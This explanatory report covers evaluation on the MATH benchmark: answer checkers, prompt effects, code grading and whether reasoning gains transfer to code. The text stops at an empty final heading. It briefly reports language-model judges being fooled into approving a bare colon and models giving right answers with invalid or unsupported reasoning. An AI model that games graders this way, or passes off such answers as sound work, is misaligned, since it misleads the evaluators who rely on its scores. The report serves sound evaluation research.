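# Measuring better reasoning on the MATH benchmark and its transfer to code

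## The benchmarks, the interventions and the question of transfer

MATH, released in 2021, is a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. Researchers use it to measure how well language models solve problems that take several steps of reasoning. They also use it to test new ways of training or running a model. They count how many more MATH problems the model solves with the new method, then give the same model a set of programming tasks. If the programming score also rises, they take this as evidence that the method improves reasoning in general. How far that conclusion holds depends partly on what the benchmarks contain and partly on what a computer can check when it marks an answer.

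### MATH and the sets around it

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of problems from American school contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus), and each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, while AIME questions are level 5. Every problem comes with a full written solution, in which a typesetting command draws a box around the final answer so that a program can find it and compare it with a model's answer.

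One short problem concerns a boy called Tom, who owns six marbles. Three are yellow and indistinguishable, and the others are red, green and blue. The solver must say how many different pairs Tom could pick. The reference solution splits the count into two cases. Either both marbles are yellow, which can happen in one way, or they have different colours, which leaves a choice of two colours out of four:

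$$1 + \binom{4}{2} = 1 + 6 = 7.$$

The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to see that the yellow marbles are interchangeable, which is the hard part. Treating all six marbles as distinct gives the wrong answer, 15. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted problems like this, where the solver has to find an approach before calculating anything.

Most recent studies report results on only 500 of the test problems, a subset now known as MATH-500. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it while collecting human judgements of individual solution steps at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. The subset closely matches the full test set in subject and difficulty, and later researchers adopted it because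 it takes less compute to run.

Two other sets are often used alongside it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. AMC23 has 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12 contests, so each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical recent line-up, combining MATH-500, AMC23 and several other tests with 400 Python programming tasks.

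### From single digits to the ceiling

In the first tests on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 solved only 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems. For a rough human comparison, they gave 20 problems to each of several university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Extrapolating from how scores rose with model size, they estimated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%. No one could build a model that large, so they concluded that progress would require new methods.

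Progress came much faster than the extrapolation implied. By 2023 Lightman and colleagues had reached 78.2% on their 500 problems, using a model derived from GPT-4 to generate many solutions to each problem and a second model to choose among them. The leading systems now solve nearly all of the problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a public leaderboard, with 96.4% in January 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. On Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, GPT-5 scores 99.4%, which leaves three problems unsolved.

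However, OpenAI's o3 scores 99.2% on one of the two leaderboards and 94.6% on the other. Vals AI drew its own sample of 500 problems from MATH, and differences in prompts, settings and marking may also contribute to the gap. At 4.6 percentage points, the gap is larger than many of the improvements that researchers report.

A benchmark on which the best models miss only three problems cannot show whether a new method improves them. This is one reason studies of new methods mostly use small open models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores 44.4% on the Vals AI leaderboard, so it has plenty of room to improve. Researchers also need a model's weights to train it or alter its internal computation, and companies generally keep the weights of their strongest models private. Small models also cost less to use. Cobbe and colleagues remarked in 2021 that their 6-billion-parameter model was far more convenient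 for research than the 175-billion one. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on both mathematics and code from a steering method, with all experiments run on a single graphics processor using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The drawback of this convenience is that most of the controlled evidence concerns models of roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters. A method that helps a model that solves half of MATH may not help one that solves nearly all of it, and MATH can no longer be used to test this. Epoch AI's *AI in math* tracks the leading models on harder problem sets, including Epoch's own FrontierMath.

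### Kinds of intervention

An intervention, in what follows, is any deliberate change to a model or to how it runs, whose effect researchers then measure against the base model, meaning the model as it stood before. Rewording the prompt is the simplest case. Four others account for most of the literature:

- Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, while it runs. The weights stay as they were.
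- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked solutions that people or another model have written.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on its own attempts and rewards those that an automatic check marks correct.
- Selection by a verifier draws many solutions from an unchanged model and returns the one that a second model, the verifier, scores highest.

Selecting among a model's answers can raise its score substantially without improving the model itself. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), one 7-billion-parameter model solved 25 of the 40 AMC23 problems with a single answer each, and 30 when a verifier chose among 256 attempts. A gain on code from this kind of intervention would depend on whether a verifier trained on mathematics can also judge programs, and would not show that the underlying model had learned to reason better.

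Mathematics became the usual testing ground for all of these mainly because it is easy to mark. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, point to its well-posed problems and unambiguous solutions, whose answers are often a single number or expression. A program can mark thousands of boxed answers without the judge that an essay needs. People sometimes rewrite contest questions that don't suit automatic marking. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AIMO Validation AMC*, which documents a related set of 83 contest problems, describes the conversion of multiple-choice questions into questions with whole-number answers. For instance, a question about a probability became a request for the numerator plus the denominator of the simplified fraction.

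Researchers also use this easy check of the final answer to build their interventions. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on a teacher model's solutions that reached the right answer, and used answer correctness as the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues derived their steering vectors from points in a solution where ten continuations either all reached the right answer or all missed it. In each case, the final answer is used both to build the intervention and to score it, so nobody needs to look at the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues are an exception, since they paid people to label some 800,000 individual steps, but that is expensive and few have repeated it.

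### Three senses of "correct"

This matters because papers in the field use words such as "truth" and "correct" for at least three different properties.

The most common measure of better reasoning is final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's last answer matches the reference, whatever came before it. Wang and colleagues use the term "truth" direction for a direction in a model's activations that separates solutions heading for a right answer from those heading for a wrong one. This definition is clear enough, but it is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "truth".

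A stricter sense concerns the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its final answer, also called a chain of thought. A trace has step validity if each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Step validity and a correct final answer do not always go together. Suppose a model given the problem of Tom's marbles wrote that there are six marbles, plus one because a colour repeats, and boxed 7. It would get full marks for an argument that makes no sense. Lightman and colleagues note that models trained only on final answers regularly reach correct ones through incorrect reasoning. The opposite case appears in a sample output displayed by Vals AI, where the problem is to add 1/cos²10°, 1/sin²20° and 1/sin²40°. The model correctly reduces the sum to 3 plus three squared cotangents, and correctly estimates these as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then gives their total as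 about 8 instead of about 9, so it boxes 11 instead of 12 and scores zero, although nearly all of the trace is sound.

MATH does not measure honesty, meaning whether a model reports what it knows and admits what it does not. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The AMC, one of the contests from which the problems come, gives some credit for leaving a question blank. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), it awards 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for an error. With five options, a blind guess is worth 1.2 points on average, so a contestant should answer only if the chance of being right exceeds one in four. Microsoft's researchers kept this rule when they tested their Phi-4 model on the November 2024 contests, and allowed it to answer "blank". Standard evaluations on AMC23 report only accuracy. Even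 if an intervention has "truth" in its name, a higher score on MATH or AMC23 is therefore not evidence that it has made a model more honest.

### In-domain, out-of-domain and transfer

A task is in-domain for an intervention if it is of the same kind as the data researchers used to build the intervention, and out-of-domain otherwise. Wang and colleagues built their steering vectors from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, so the test problems of both sets and AMC23 are in-domain for their method, and programming tasks are out-of-domain.

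"Out-of-domain" describes only the distance between a task and the intervention, so the model may still have met similar tasks in pre-training, the initial phase in which it learns from a huge body of text. That text normally contains a great deal of code, and outsiders rarely know exactly what else it contains. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the study by Wang and colleagues, solved about 80% of one set of Python tasks before their intervention, so programming was not new to it. The mathematics may not have been new to the models either. Lightman and colleagues thought it likely that some MATH test problems were in their models' pre-training data, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen models can complete some MATH-500 and AMC23 problems from a truncated version, which is consistent with having seen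 them before.

The literature uses "out-of-distribution" more loosely. Lightman and colleagues applied the term to recent AMC exams when testing verifiers trained on MATH, although MATH draws on earlier AMC exams, because they wanted fresh questions that the model could not have memorised. That is reasonable to test, but a good result on a new mathematics exam is weak evidence of transfer to code.

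Transfer is a change in out-of-domain performance that an intervention built on in-domain data causes. It can be negative. The plainest way to express it is in percentage points, the simple difference between two percentages, but many papers report relative improvement, which divides that difference by the starting score. In one experiment by Huan and colleagues, fine-tuning took a 14-billion-parameter model from 60.4% to 85.0% on MATH-500, a gain of 24.6 percentage points or a relative improvement of 41%. Their measure of transfer, the Transferability Index, uses relative improvements throughout. It averages them over a group of non-mathematical benchmarks, averages them over the mathematical ones, and divides:

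$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100.$$

A value above zero counts as positive transfer. The index is useful for comparing many models quickly, but it can mislead anyone interested specifically in code. The fine-tuned model just mentioned has a positive index for reasoning outside mathematics, yet its score on the code benchmark in that group fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Its score on a planning benchmark rose from the base model's 10.7% to 68.6%, a relative gain large enough to outweigh everything else in the average. This report therefore considers the code scores separately.

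A higher MATH score after an intervention built on mathematics is not enough to show that a model has become better at programming. The model may get more answers right without taking sounder steps, and sounder steps in algebra may not carry over to writing software. A higher code score after the same intervention is relevant evidence, but the model may only have become better at finishing its answers in the format the marking program requires, or the difference may come from a handful of tasks whose results changed by chance. Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other domains.

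## How mathematical answers and programs are graded

A script can grade MATH answers because each problem has one boxed reference answer. Many different programs can solve the same programming task, so a script grades code by running it and checking the output. Both methods involve choices that affect the score, and papers often don't report them.

### Marking a mathematical answer

The script first builds a prompt, which may contain only the question or may add an instruction to think step by step, a few solved examples and a rule about how to present the answer. The model then writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so a second run should give the same text. Under sampling it draws tokens at random, favouring the probable ones, and researchers often average over several runs. *From Accuracy to Robustness*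 (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) averages over 32 attempts per problem on AMC23. With either method, generation stops at a maximum number of tokens, even if the model has not reached an answer.

The script next extracts the answer, usually by taking the contents of the last box in the text. If there is no box, some scripts record no answer and give zero, while others use the last number they can find. Normalisation then removes differences with no mathematical meaning, such as spaces or dollar signs, and an equivalence test compares what remains with the reference.

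Suppose the correct answer is one half, which the reference gives in LaTeX, the typesetting language of the MATH solutions, as `\frac{1}{2}`. Three models box the correct answers `\frac{1}{2}`, `1/2` and `0.5`, but a character-by-character comparison accepts only the first. A normaliser that converts simple slash fractions to LaTeX makes `1/2` match too. To accept `0.5`, the script can evaluate both answers as numbers and check that they differ by less than some tolerance, or it can use a computer algebra system to subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. The algebraic method is more general, since it can also match (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1.

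Many recent studies check answers with Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical setup. The Skywork developers compared several checkers by hand on a small sample and found that two of the alternatives produced more false positives and false negatives than Math-Verify. They then used Math-Verify to parse the model's answer into a string and accepted the answer if the string matched the reference exactly. Otherwise, they ran the library's equivalence test. They left the reference unparsed for the string comparison because parsing can alter the expression. They warn that Math-Verify can still give wrong results for unusual formatting and problems with several answers.

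### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested how often four such checkers reject correct answers, without using a language model. The audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, so every rejection is an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify had the lowest rate when set to read plain expressions, and accepted 79.9% with its default LaTeX setting. The two settings disagreed on almost half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers.

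Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting, which could accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop after it. A correct answer boxed as `\frac{1}{2}.` may therefore lose the mark. A widely used string-based checker rejected about a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals.

The audit also turned up a false acceptance. One checker compared numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. If the right answer is 10,000 and a model gives 10,001, the relative error is

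$$\frac{|10001 - 10000|}{10000} = 10^{-4},$$

which is just within the tolerance, so the wrong answer passes. This checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one at or above it. The other three rejected them all. About one in six of the whole numbers in the test was large enough to trigger the fault, so it would matter little on a benchmark whose answers are mostly small.

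Xin's audit put a full stop in the box far more often than real models do, so its percentages do not estimate the error in benchmark scores. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also synthetic, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. Measurements on real outputs give smaller but still substantial error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers, including Math-Verify, on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to problems from four mathematical datasets. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult dataset. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's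 verdicts as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

Scores on mathematics are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. In one example from *TinyV* (2025), which catalogues these errors, the reference answer ends an interval with +∞ and the model writes ∞.

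A second language model can instead judge whether two answers agree. This helps with unusual notation but reintroduces errors that rules avoid. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and still rejected 16.2% of right ones. Other researchers have got such judges to approve a response containing only a colon. Huang and colleagues had better results when they kept the rules and used a model only to check answers that the rules had rejected. The share of correct answers recognised rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

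A checker's errors may not cancel out when scores before and after an intervention are compared, because the intervention can change how a model writes its answers. For example, a model that solves exactly half of MATH-500 scores 44.8% if the checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers. If training on solutions in the style of the reference leads the model to write every answer in a form the checker recognises, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 5.2 percentage points with no additional problem solved. This is the largest such gain possible with that checker and model, but it is plausible, since Gupta and Joshi report that changing the answer extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

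### Prompts and output limits

Prompts can have an even larger effect. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models on 238 MATH problems from the three easier levels, using three prompts. The first gave the question followed by "Answer:", the second added "Let's think step by step", and the third put three worked examples before that instruction. Everything else stayed the same, including greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 output tokens. All three prompts also told the models to reason in no more than four short steps and end with the answer on a line beginning with `####`. Accuracy for six of the models was as follows.

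| Model | Question only | "Step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 27.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.4% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.0% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 25.2% | 22.3% | 39.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 3.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

Worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's score by 42 percentage points, nearly tripling it. The problems in the examples were to calculate 7 + 8 and 3², and to solve x + 2 = 5. They can hardly have taught the model any competition mathematics, but they did show it very short solutions that ended with the required line. Qwen3-8B also took less time per problem with the examples, averaging 11.5 seconds instead of 13.3, which suggests that it wrote less and more often finished before the limit. On GSM8K, whose problems need less working, the same model scored 79.0% without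 examples and 81.9% with them under the same rule about the final line, so it could evidently follow the rule when the solution was short enough.

More examples can lower a model's score, as they did for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which fell by 12 points. Gemma scores far higher than Qwen3-8B when the prompt contains only the question, but slightly lower when it includes worked examples.

Phi-4-Reasoning is the extreme case. When Manik and Wang regraded its outputs with a lenient script that searched the whole response for a likely answer, its score when prompted with only the question rose from 3.8% to 45.0%. The model tended to write long traces that did not end in the required line. The lenient search may sometimes pick up a number the model did not mean as its answer, so 45.0% could be too high, but 3.8% clearly does not measure the model's mathematical ability.

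*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, a baseline on GSM8K for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The model scored about 20% when given only the question, and 64% when also asked to solve the problem step by step and write the final number on a new line after `####`. Kim and Han used greedy decoding with a limit of 300 tokens, and their script took the last number in the text if it could not find the marker.

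They attribute the improvement to the parseable final answer, which probably explains much of it, but the new prompt also asked for step-by-step work, which can help a model solve the problem. The fallback makes the cause harder to identify, because a response to the bare question could be marked correct without any special format as long as the right number came last. The two scores therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning rather than better presentation. They do show that a different prompt can add 44 percentage points without any change to the weights or activations, so a study of steering or training has to use the same prompt before and after.

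A fair comparison needs a fixed prompt, but that isn't quite enough. If the base model handles the prompt badly, as Qwen3-8B did with the bare question, almost anything that makes it write shorter solutions or end them properly will look like a large improvement in mathematics. A fairer baseline uses a prompt and token limit that normally let the model finish its solutions.

### Running a program against tests

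Grading code begins in much the same way. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a benchmark of contest problems. The prompt contains a problem statement, sample inputs and outputs, and an empty code block for the model to fill in. A script extracts the code from the response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection, 4 gigabytes of memory and six seconds for each test. The script gives the program inputs that the model has not seen and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A single wrong output, crash or timeout results in a score of zero for the task.

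The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes. Researchers could estimate it by generating k programs for each task and checking whether any of them works, but that gives a noisy result. They instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include a correct one. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k programs and C(n − c, k) ways to choose only failures, so

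$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 of them pass. Pass@1 is the share that passed, 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice of k programs includes a correct one, so pass@k is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

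Pass@5 is so much higher because it gives the model five chances and assumes that someone can tell which program works, which is often difficult in practice. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, found that Qwen3-8B reached 55.8% at pass@1 on one set of contest problems and 67.0% at pass@8. When a second copy of the model chose among the eight programs without seeing the hidden tests, the score was 58.3%. Pass@1 is the natural counterpart to final-answer accuracy on MATH, and the code results in the rest of this report are pass@1 unless stated otherwise.

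### Weak tests and the older code benchmarks

A program that passes all its tests may still be wrong. Consider a task that asks for the largest number in a list, and this solution:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

A program meant to return the largest number in a list might correctly return 9 for the list 3, 9, 4 but return 0 for the list −5, −2, which doesn't contain 0. If the benchmark tests only positive numbers, the program gets full marks.

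HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks from 2021 that researchers still use widely, had many gaps of this sort. HumanEval has 164 hand-written tasks, each asking for a single Python function, and MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners. Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to make such tests more thorough. According to Gupta and Joshi, EvalPlus expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and pass@k fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Liu, Xia and colleagues also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. The extended versions are HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 tasks, and MBPP+, which has 378. One task is worth 0.61 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 0.26 on MBPP+.

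Extended tests are the better choice because they catch many real errors, but they can also reject a program for how it handles an input that the task description never mentioned. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment in which MBPP's original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. The experimenter inspected such programs and found that only about half were wrong. The others had failed the extra tests for reasons that a human reader would excuse.

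Weak tests also affect benchmarks built from real software. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in such software, and one audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that an incorrect repair passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. These studies suggest that rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites for code err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Toshniwal and colleagues describe both kinds of error for code, since a correct program can also fail because of how it formats its output, and they consider unit tests a noisier signal than symbolic checking of mathematics.

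In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, EvalPlus added tests but kept the old task descriptions, so a model that saw a correct solution during pre-training can reproduce it and pass the new tests too. Ivanova and colleagues describe HumanEval, MBPP and similar sets as static snapshots that are largely saturated, and cite contamination from training data as a well-documented weakness. Small models can still improve on these sets, but it is hard to know whether they are writing better programs or recalling familiar ones more reliably.

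### Fresh problems and predicted outputs

LiveCodeBench, which appeared in 2024, tries to solve this by adding new problems over time from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has a release date, so researchers can restrict a test to problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. Early versions of the benchmark also tested models on repairing faulty code, executing code and predicting test outputs. Versions 5 and 6 test only program writing.

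Researchers choose a range of problem dates as well as a version, so the version number alone does not identify the test. Toshniwal and colleagues used version 6 problems from August 2024 to May 2025, and Qwen3-8B scored 55.8%. Ivanova and colleagues used only problems from February to May 2025, and the same model scored 46.3% in Python. The two evaluations also differed in other settings, so the dates may not explain the whole gap. A paper that takes its baseline from one publication and its new result from its own run could report a difference of this size even if the model had not changed. Date ranges also become less useful over time, because a model whose training data runs past May 2025 could have seen every problem in both sets.

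LiveCodeBench tests only Python, so Ivanova and colleagues built Multi-LCB to measure how well scores carry over to eleven other languages. Some models' scores barely carry over. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% of the problems in Python, but 44.2% of the same problems in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript, but this gap seems unlikely to reflect a difference in problem-solving ability, because TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript and shares most of its syntax. The way the model wrapped its JavaScript or read the input may have made otherwise sound programs fail.

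Unlike these other benchmarks, CRUXEval tests whether a model can follow a program step by step. In its output-prediction task, the model receives a short Python function and an input and has to say what the function returns. For example, if the function reverses a string and puts it in capitals, and the input is "abc", the answer is "CBA". The script compares the model's answer with the true output, much as it would compare a number on MATH. CRUXEval also has a reverse task, in which the model must find an input that gives a stated output. A gain on CRUXEval after mathematical training would be interesting, since careful tracing of a calculation might well help with both, but it would be little evidence that the model had become better at designing an algorithm.

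### What the two kinds of score have in common

Different scripts grade MATH solutions and code, but both can only grade an answer they can extract. A mathematical solution that stops before the boxed final answer usually scores zero, as does a program that stops halfway through a function. An intervention that makes a model write less, or finish its answers properly, can therefore raise both scores.

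Suppose a base model runs out of tokens on 10% of the MATH problems and 10% of the programming tasks, and would have solved half of these if it had finished. An intervention that only shortens its reasoning traces could add 5 percentage points to each score. A paper might present this as a gain in mathematical reasoning that transfers to code, even though the model has acquired no new ability in either. The two gains would not be independent evidence, because they have the same cause. Finishing within the limit is useful to users, but a larger token limit might have had the same effect.

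Researchers can check for this fairly easily by counting the outputs with no extractable answer before and after the intervention, and by repeating the test with a higher limit. They can also compare the two versions only on problems that both finished, though this favours easier problems and so may miss a gain on harder ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend that papers report the checker's version and settings and the rate of invalid responses. For reinforcement learning, they also recommend a control run that rewards the model only for using the right format. If that control gains as much on code as the model rewarded for correct mathematics, the mathematics was not responsible for the transfer.

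## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Someone has to read the steps in a solution to find out how often a right answer comes from bad reasoning. Several groups have done this since early 2025 and found that many right answers to hard problems come with flawed steps.

### A right answer from wrong cases

One example appears in the appendix of the steering study by Wang and colleagues. They steered Qwen3-8B along a "truth" direction and gave it this problem from MATH-500: For how many integers k from −500 to 500 does the following equation have exactly one real solution?

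$$\log(kx) = 2\log(x+2)$$

The reference answer is 501. To derive it, note that a logarithm needs a positive argument, so x must be greater than −2 and kx must be positive. Under those conditions the equation is equivalent to kx = (x + 2)², which rearranges to

$$x^2 + (4-k)x + 4 = 0.$$

If a root of this quadratic is greater than −2, then (x + 2)² is positive, and so is kx. It is therefore enough to count the roots above −2. The discriminant is (4 − k)² − 16 = k(k − 8). If the roots are r and s, their sum is k − 4 and their product is 4, so

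$$(r+2)(s+2) = 4 + 2(k-4) + 4 = 2k.$$

The count then goes as follows.

- For negative k, the discriminant is positive, so there are two real roots. Since 2k is negative, one root lies above −2 and the other below it. Each of the 500 values from −500 to −1 gives exactly one solution.
- For k = 0, the left side is the logarithm of zero, so there is no solution.
- For k from 1 to 7, the discriminant is negative and there is no real root.
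- For k = 8, the only root is x = 2, which gives one solution.
- For k above 8, there are two different roots. Their sum and product are both positive, so both roots are positive and both count.

The total is 500 + 1 = 501.

The steered model's printed solution starts well, with the observation that the domain of the logarithm can rule out one of two roots, which is the key to the problem. For positive k, however, it incorrectly counts exactly one solution whenever 4 < k ≤ 8. At k = 5 the quadratic is x² − x + 4 = 0, whose discriminant is −15, so there is no real solution. There is also none at k = 6 or k = 7. For negative k, the argument is only that at most one root can fall between −2 and 0, so there might be none. Even if every negative k does give one solution, the printed cases add up to 504, but the boxed answer is 501, with "careful counting" given as the justification.

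Without steering, the model looked only for a zero discriminant, concluded that k = 8 was the only value, and scored zero. It missed all the negative values but was right about positive k, where the steered solution is wrong. Wang and colleagues present the example as a success for steering. The steered model did begin to consider the domain, but its answer does not follow from its argument. The printed text may condense what the model wrote, but that would not explain the false claim about k between 4 and 8.

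### How often right answers have faulty reasoning

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with contest experience graded solutions by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The graders required every step to be valid, and three experts reviewed each verdict in turn. The final-answer problems came from three sources.

| Source | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
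|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models therefore got 80.1% of the answers right but reasoned soundly on only 39.7% of the problems. Developers use the OpenMathReasoning collection for training, so flawed solutions of this kind could end up in the next model's data. According to the paper's table, 42.3% of the right answers in that collection have flawed reasoning. The paper's text mistakenly gives this share as 57.7%, which is the share with sound reasoning.

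These figures depend on a strict standard. Logical fallacies were the main fault in about 60% of the flawed solutions, and guessing in 34%. Guessing here includes working out a few small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming it continues. This can be sensible for a contestant who only has to supply a number, and the number is often right for a good reason. But this method would earn little credit at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to prove their results.

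Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used a more lenient standard by telling their graders to overlook small errors that did not affect the answer. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 problems from MATH-500, 90 from the AIME and 100 at olympiad level, and still found faulty solutions with right answers in every setting. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B described seven steps that would solve an AIME problem, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

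The share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose with problem difficulty and also depended on the kind of model. On the AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, a general model almost 50 times its size, because the larger model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. None of the six models was a reasoning model that writes very long traces.

The main aim of that study was to find out whether drawing more solutions per problem helps. With up to 256 attempts and a second model choosing among them, accuracy rose by either measure, but the gap between the automatic score and the human one remained. Pass@k suffered most, because it takes only one lucky attempt. If a model has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by luck on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts is

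$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92.$$

A high pass@k on a hard benchmark may therefore say little about what a model can work out.

Some of these lucky answers may come from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for right answers and sorted its faulty solutions into six types. The most common was failing to check a precondition, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another, the "miracle step," is a jump from confused working to the correct expression with no derivation in between, much like the 501 in the logarithm example.

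To test whether the model already had access to the answers, Mang and colleagues had it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely responses. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorisation from pre-training is a likely contributor, but they acknowledge the link is a correlation. A model could also narrow down an answer from features of the question.

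Stronger models make the same kinds of error less often. On 32 questions, GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them with faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was faulty in 8 of its 27 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. Mang and colleagues chose these questions because the small model's reasoning was faulty every time it answered them correctly, so the rates on an ordinary benchmark would be lower.

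All of these studies depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a sound step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this by using artificial word problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step of a solution needs, so another program can check a model's trace line by line. They trained models of 124 million parameters, small by current standards, entirely on valid traces. On problems no harder than those in training, correct answers and valid traces almost always occurred together. The hardest test problems needed 23 operations, compared with a maximum of 15 in training. The model answered 58% of these correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had no arithmetic or syntax errors but used the wrong quantity in a step, which a reader checking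 only the arithmetic would miss.

In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled some of the text in the training traces. The model trained with the mildest scrambling produced no traces that passed the check, but it got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. At least for small models on artificial problems, a trace can help to produce a right answer without being a valid argument for it. Puduppully and colleagues add that an invalid trace does not rule out useful computation inside the model.

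### What rewarding right answers does to the steps

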